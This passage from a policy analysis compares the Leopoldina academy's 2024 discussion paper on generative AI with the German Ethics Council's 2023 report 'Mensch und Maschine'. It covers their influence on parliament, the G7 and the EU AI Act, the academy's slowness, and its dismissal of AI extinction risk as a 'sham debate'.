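The Leopoldina also advises heads of government through the G7, bypassing the EU institutions. Before each G7 summit, the host country's academy leads the seven national academies in drafting joint statements, which they hand to the host government. Statements in 2019, 2024 and 2025 addressed AI. In May 2025 Rockenbach took part in a panel in Ottawa on data security and the regulation of AI, according to the Leopoldina (2025). The Leopoldina's newsletter reported that the academies also handed their recommendations to the Canadian government, which held the G7 presidency, but this is not evidence that the government used them.

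The G7 results closest to the academies' themes originated before the academies' statements. France and Canada announced the plan for the Global Partnership on AI in December 2018, before the 2019 statement, although the partnership was not launched until 2020. G7 leaders agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, months before the academies' 2024 statement. In June 2025, five weeks after the Ottawa meeting, the leaders issued a text called "AI for Prosperity". It concentrated on getting governments and small companies to use AI, whereas Rockenbach's panel had discussed how to regulate it.

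## Comparison with the German Ethics Council, and the criticism that academy advice is slow or cautious

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) published its report on AI on 20 March 2023, nearly 19 months before the Leopoldina published its paper on generative AI. The Bundestag had asked for the Council's report, so there is better evidence that politicians received it than that they received the Leopoldina's paper, but no better evidence that they acted on it. Judith Simon helped lead work on the report and later co-wrote the paper, so the two are less independent than they look. The academy was slow to publish on generative AI, but whether it was also too cautious depends on what critics mean by caution.

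### Mandate, length and authority

In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, asked the German Ethics Council for a multidisciplinary opinion on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. The Bundestag had already set up Enquete Commissions on AI and on vocational training in the digital age. According to the Council's web page *Humans and Machines*, the opinion was meant to give this debate a more fundamental grounding. Simon and her co-authors mention no such request for their paper.

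The Council also has a firmer legal basis. Under the Ethics Council Act of 2007, it advises the Bundestag and the federal government, each of which can commission opinions and proposes half of the members. Some members have worked in politics. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a deputy chair at the time of the report, had been minister of state for culture under Gerhard Schröder. In the Council's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2020), he promised to bring both kinds of experience to its work.

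The German National Library lists the German Ethics Council's report at 402 pages, though the Council's chair, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, put it at 300 when she presented it. The Council's summary alone is about twice as long as the academy's whole paper.

| | Ethics Council, 2023 | Discussion paper, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Request from the Bundestag's president | Contribution by three professors |
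| Length | 402 pages | 30 pages |
| Whose view | The Council's, with disagreements noted | The three authors' |
| Fields | Medicine, schools, public communication, public administration | Generative AI in general |
| Recommendations | 39 for the four fields, and further general ones | A few general demands |

The Council's summary, *Mensch und Maschine* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), sets out the 39 recommendations field by field. Many are broad, but some identify laws the Council considered inadequate. It argued, for example, that neither the EU's Digital Services Act nor two German media laws made platforms reveal enough about how they select and delete content. It also suggested considering a public European alternative to commercial social media, perhaps run by a foundation to keep it independent of the state. Simon and colleagues were far less specific about the gaps they saw in the law.

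### Does AI widen or narrow what people can do?

The Council judged each use of AI by how handing a task to a machine affects human "authorship", meaning people's ability to act on their own reasons and take responsibility for the result. Delegation can widen authorship, narrow it, or replace the human action altogether. Choosing to delegate is also an exercise of authorship, so replacement is not wrong in itself. The Council gave most weight to how the choice affects other people, above all those the system helps make decisions about.

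One of its examples is software that helps social services judge whether a child is at risk. Caseworkers often rely on intuition, and software can widen their capacity to act by grounding their decisions more firmly in data and correcting their mistakes. But people tend to trust a computed result more than a human judgement (automation bias). Caseworkers can therefore gradually come to defer to software that is only meant to advise them, even though they still formally make the decision.

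The balance may be different for the families, because distorted data can unjustly deprive them of opportunities. The Council also pointed out that people benefit from working out with a caseworker what help they need, because they experience themselves as able to change their situation. Software that replaces this conversation may therefore weaken the help, even when the assessment is correct. Simon, who presented this part of the report with Buyx (2023) in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, added a limit that better data cannot remove. If software gives a 99 per cent probability that someone will commit a crime, nobody can know whether this person belongs to the remaining one per cent.

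The Council wanted the authorities to examine whether caseworkers should have to give reasons for following the software, rather than for departing from it. This remedy was unusually practical, because a ministry could write such a duty into an administrative rule. It was also distinctive enough that a later reader could probably trace it back to the Council. Simon and colleagues described the same problem in 2024, that software meant to assist with decisions can gradually come to make them, but proposed no comparable procedure.

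### The report in parliament and government

Because Schäuble had requested the report, it had a recipient before it was written. But by the time the Council finished it, Germany had elected a new Bundestag and Schäuble was no longer its president. On 19 September 2023 the Council presented the report again, at an evening for members of parliament. According to the German Ethics Council's *Parliamentary Evening (2023)*, there were many questions, and Buyx was pleased by the members' great interest. This is the Council's account of its own event, but it shows that members heard the arguments.

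The report reached a subcommittee on global health on 11 March 2024. The theologian Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl, a member of the Council, answered the subcommittee's questions about AI and digital health. His answers, in *Ethik und Datenschutz im Kontext von KI und Digital Health* (Lob-Hüdepohl 2024), drew mainly on three of the Council's opinions, including the one on AI. Here the Council's report had an advantage over the academy's paper, because Lob-Hüdepohl could cite a position that a statutory body had adopted.

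All of this belongs to the first step of the test, receipt. The second step requires a policymaker to cite the report, and on these occasions the Council or its members brought it up. The government did not mention the Council in its December 2025 answer on AI in science, though science was not one of the report's four fields.

One of the Ethics Council's recommendations closely resembles a provision of the AI Act. The Ethics Council considered it unjustifiable, with the technology then available, to use audio and video surveillance to analyse pupils' attention and emotions. Some members wanted a ban, while others would have allowed the practice in future if it demonstrably improved learning and did not harm privacy and autonomy unacceptably. The AI Act now prohibits systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission had not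 proposed this ban. The European Parliament included it in its position of June 2023, three months after the Ethics Council's report.

The timing fits, but the EU's data protection authorities had called in June 2021 for a general ban on emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions. Their call is a more likely source than a German report whose authors disagreed about a ban. The resemblance therefore does not show that the advice changed a decision, which is the fourth step.

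### Judith Simon's double role

Simon and Nida-Rümelin were the spokespersons of the Council's working group. By the end of 2024, Simon was a deputy chair of the Council (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024). The Bundestag's research committee invited her in April 2023, five weeks after the Council's report, probably more because of that report than because of her part in the academies' 2021 statement.

At the press conference Simon also presented the themes that recurred across the Council's four fields, including unequal power over data, digital technology as critical infrastructure, discrimination and the need for transparency. All of these also appear among the seven problem areas in the academy's paper. Simon and colleagues cite the Council's report among earlier work on the opportunities and risks of AI, but their paper's list of contributors mentions only Simon's chair at the University of Hamburg.

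There was nothing improper in this, since her membership of the Council was public and a philosopher who specialises in information technology is an obvious choice for both bodies. But a minister who found the same warning in both texts would be wrong to count it as two independent opinions. Both texts still reflect more than her own view, because the whole Council was responsible for the report and the paper had a lawyer and a computer scientist as co-authors.

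The paper is most distinctive in its treatment of explanations. The Council noted that methods exist for making opaque systems understandable, and that choosing and applying them is technically demanding. Simon and colleagues rejected after-the-fact explanations as unreliable, drawing on a 2022 study that von Luxburg co-wrote. If a policymaker adopted this argument, the academy's paper would be a more plausible source than the Council. The Council would be the more plausible source of a general demand for fairness or transparency, since it published first.

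Even within the academy, researchers emphasise different things. The computer scientist Klaus-Robert Müller, a Leopoldina member, says that explainable AI lets researchers "actually watch the system learn". He was talking about scientific discovery, where the researcher wants an honest explanation, while Simon and colleagues were worried about a bank that has a motive to supply a misleading one. Both can be right, but an official who asked the academy whether explainable AI works could get very different answers depending on who replied.

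### How slow was the academy?

Müller made the remark in the Leopoldina's *Between the poles of depth of analysis and speed of reaction*, an interview before the academy's 2025 annual assembly on AI. The interviewer, Christoph Drösser, asked whether an organisation like the Leopoldina was agile enough to respond to such rapid technical development. The dates give some support to this doubt. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and German advisory bodies published their work on AI at very different intervals afterwards:

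| Publication | Work under way | Published | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Council's report | From October 2020, when the request came | 20 March 2023 | Under 4 months |
| ChatGPT study by the Bundestag's technology assessment office | From February 2023 | 21 April 2023 | Under 5 months |
| Academy's discussion paper | By March 2024 at the latest | 17 October 2024 | Over 22 months |

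The comparison makes the Council look faster than it was, because its report came 29 months after the request. The Council was already hearing experts in 2021, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Ethikrat hört Sachverständige zum Thema „Mensch und Maschine“ an* (2021). ChatGPT was released before the report was finished, so the report could use it as an example and received more attention. The technology assessment office is a better benchmark for speed, because it started after ChatGPT's release and needed less than three months. But parliament had commissioned its work, and its task was narrower.

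The academy can't easily blame its procedures if its advice is slow or cautious. According to the Leopoldina's *Discussion Paper on the responsible development and use of generative AI*, discussion papers let researchers contribute "flexibly and outside of formal working group processes".

The bibliography suggests that a late start was part of the reason. The earliest access date Simon and colleagues give for a web source is 1 March 2024, 15 months after ChatGPT's release. They may have begun earlier, since they record only when they last consulted each source. Waiting did improve the paper, because some of its best examples date from 2024, including the dispute over Google's Gemini images and the restrictions on AlphaFold 3. The English translation came out later still, and lists sources that Simon and colleagues or their editors last checked on 6 December 2024.

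Müller questioned whether an academy needs to keep pace with technology companies. In Müller's view, its job is reflection and fundamental ideas, and "those don't get better if they are fast". This is a good defence of the argument about explanations, which does not depend on the latest model, but it works less well for advice on a law. Drösser pointed out that the AI Act was almost ready when ChatGPT appeared and that legislators then had to revise it. They reached political agreement in December 2023, so advice on generative AI was most useful in the year before that. The Council and the technology assessment office published in that period, but the academy did not.

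Müller replied that regulation, like cybersecurity, must keep adapting. If so, a late paper can still influence the next revision, but an academy should also return to the subject regularly instead of relying on one careful paper.

The bioinformatician Thomas Lengauer, who organised the assembly with Müller and became a vice-president of the academy on the assembly's opening day, conceded more of the criticism. He described the Leopoldina as caught between depth and speed, but did not believe that AI created the same time pressure as the pandemic had. By October 2026, however, the federal cybersecurity office expected AI to speed up attacks on known software flaws, which may leave defenders only days to react. Lengauer's judgement is more convincing for questions that will still matter next year, such as who should decide about bias in a model.

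### The pandemic statements and the foresight process

According to Lengauer, the academy first made extensive use of a faster format in its "ad hoc statements" on the coronavirus. They show how quickly the Leopoldina can act and provide a clear example of policymakers taking up its advice. On 8 December 2020 the academy called for a hard lockdown over Christmas and the New Year. Chancellor Angela Merkel endorsed the call in the Bundestag the next day, and on 13 December the federal and state governments agreed to close most shops from the 16th. This clearly meets the second and third steps of the test, but it may not meet the fourth, because infections were rising and the governments might have acted anyway.

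Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science and Leopoldina member, also protested against the statement in a letter to Gerald Haug, then the academy's president. Esfeld objected that the academy was lending its authority to one political position on a scientifically and ethically disputed matter, and asked Haug to withdraw the statement. His objection is almost the opposite of the complaint that academies are slow. An academy with less time to consult is more likely to present a contested view as the view of science. A discussion paper by named authors avoids that problem, so the format would have suited quick advice on AI, but the academy did not use it quickly.

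The academy now plans to identify topics earlier. In September 2025 Rockenbach announced a trial of a continuous "foresight process", modelled on the focus group on digitalisation, which already combines a long-term view of technical developments with short-term advice. The academy wants to extend this approach to all its core topics and give politicians its results earlier, in formats that suit them.

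The policy brief on agentic AI in health care followed nine months later. It covered a technology that hospitals and regulators were still learning to handle, and it contained specific requests to the federal government. A working foresight process should produce briefs like this, but the academy's focus group on medicine could have written it without such a process. A better test of the process would be whether the academy publishes on the next major development before legislators have settled their positions.

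### Three meanings of caution

Drösser asked about speed and did not accuse the academy of being too cautious. That accusation could mean that the academy makes few firm recommendations, distrusts the technology, or avoids discussing extreme risks, and any one of these could be true without the others.

The academy's paper does make few firm recommendations. Three authors wrote it in their own names, so the usual excuse that a large committee has to agree on every sentence does not apply. The Council had many more people to satisfy and still produced 39 recommendations, although it hedged some of the boldest. For instance, it only proposed that authorities "examine" the reversed duty to give reasons. The academy's 2026 brief shows that its experts can be specific too.

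Distrust of AI varies from paper to paper. Simon and colleagues organised their whole Leopoldina paper around problems and called for more regulation. The Council was more welcoming, at least in medicine. It wanted AI tools to be available to all relevant groups of patients once careful studies had shown them to be better than conventional treatment, and it wanted medical training to include such tools quickly. It also complained that very restrictive interpretations of data protection law could hinder useful applications. The academy's medical experts similarly asked for more public support for medical AI in 2026.

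The academy's paper lists the end of humanity through AI among its "Scheindebatten", or sham debates, along with the dissolution of the labour market, legal personality for AI and claims that chatbots are conscious. Simon and colleagues support this dismissal by arguing that current systems recombine patterns without understanding or consciousness.

That argument bears on whether a chatbot is conscious, but a system that can plan and use tools could do great harm without any inner experience. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Their position contradicts the claim that the debate is a sham, although they were not writing about the Leopoldina. The paper does not discuss their reasons.

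The Council discussed the underlying philosophy at much greater length. It argued that human reason depends on having a body, a life history and a place in a culture, and that a perfect imitation of human behaviour would not prove that a machine had mental states. At the press conference, Buyx asked whether machine intelligence could ever equal human intelligence and gave the short answer "no". The Council's summary is more careful, calling it questionable whether even complex machines could ever take part in human practices of giving and acting on reasons. Both statements concern the nature of machines more than what they might do.

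The academy's leaders have taken a similar line. In 2025 Rockenbach placed the subjugation of humanity by uncontrollable AI at one extreme and almost religious hopes of merging with machines at the other. She said it was justified to fear that global technology companies would use manipulative algorithms to undermine democracy. Lengauer went somewhat further in the Leopoldina interview, calling AI an "incredibly sharp weapon" that people could misuse catastrophically. The leaders are much more willing to discuss disastrous misuse by humans than humans losing control of the systems.

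It would be odd to call this caution in the everyday sense, since a cautious adviser usually gives unlikely disasters some attention. Because the paper set the question aside, it also gives no help to officials who are now building up the government's capacity to assess advanced models and must decide which dangerous abilities to test for.
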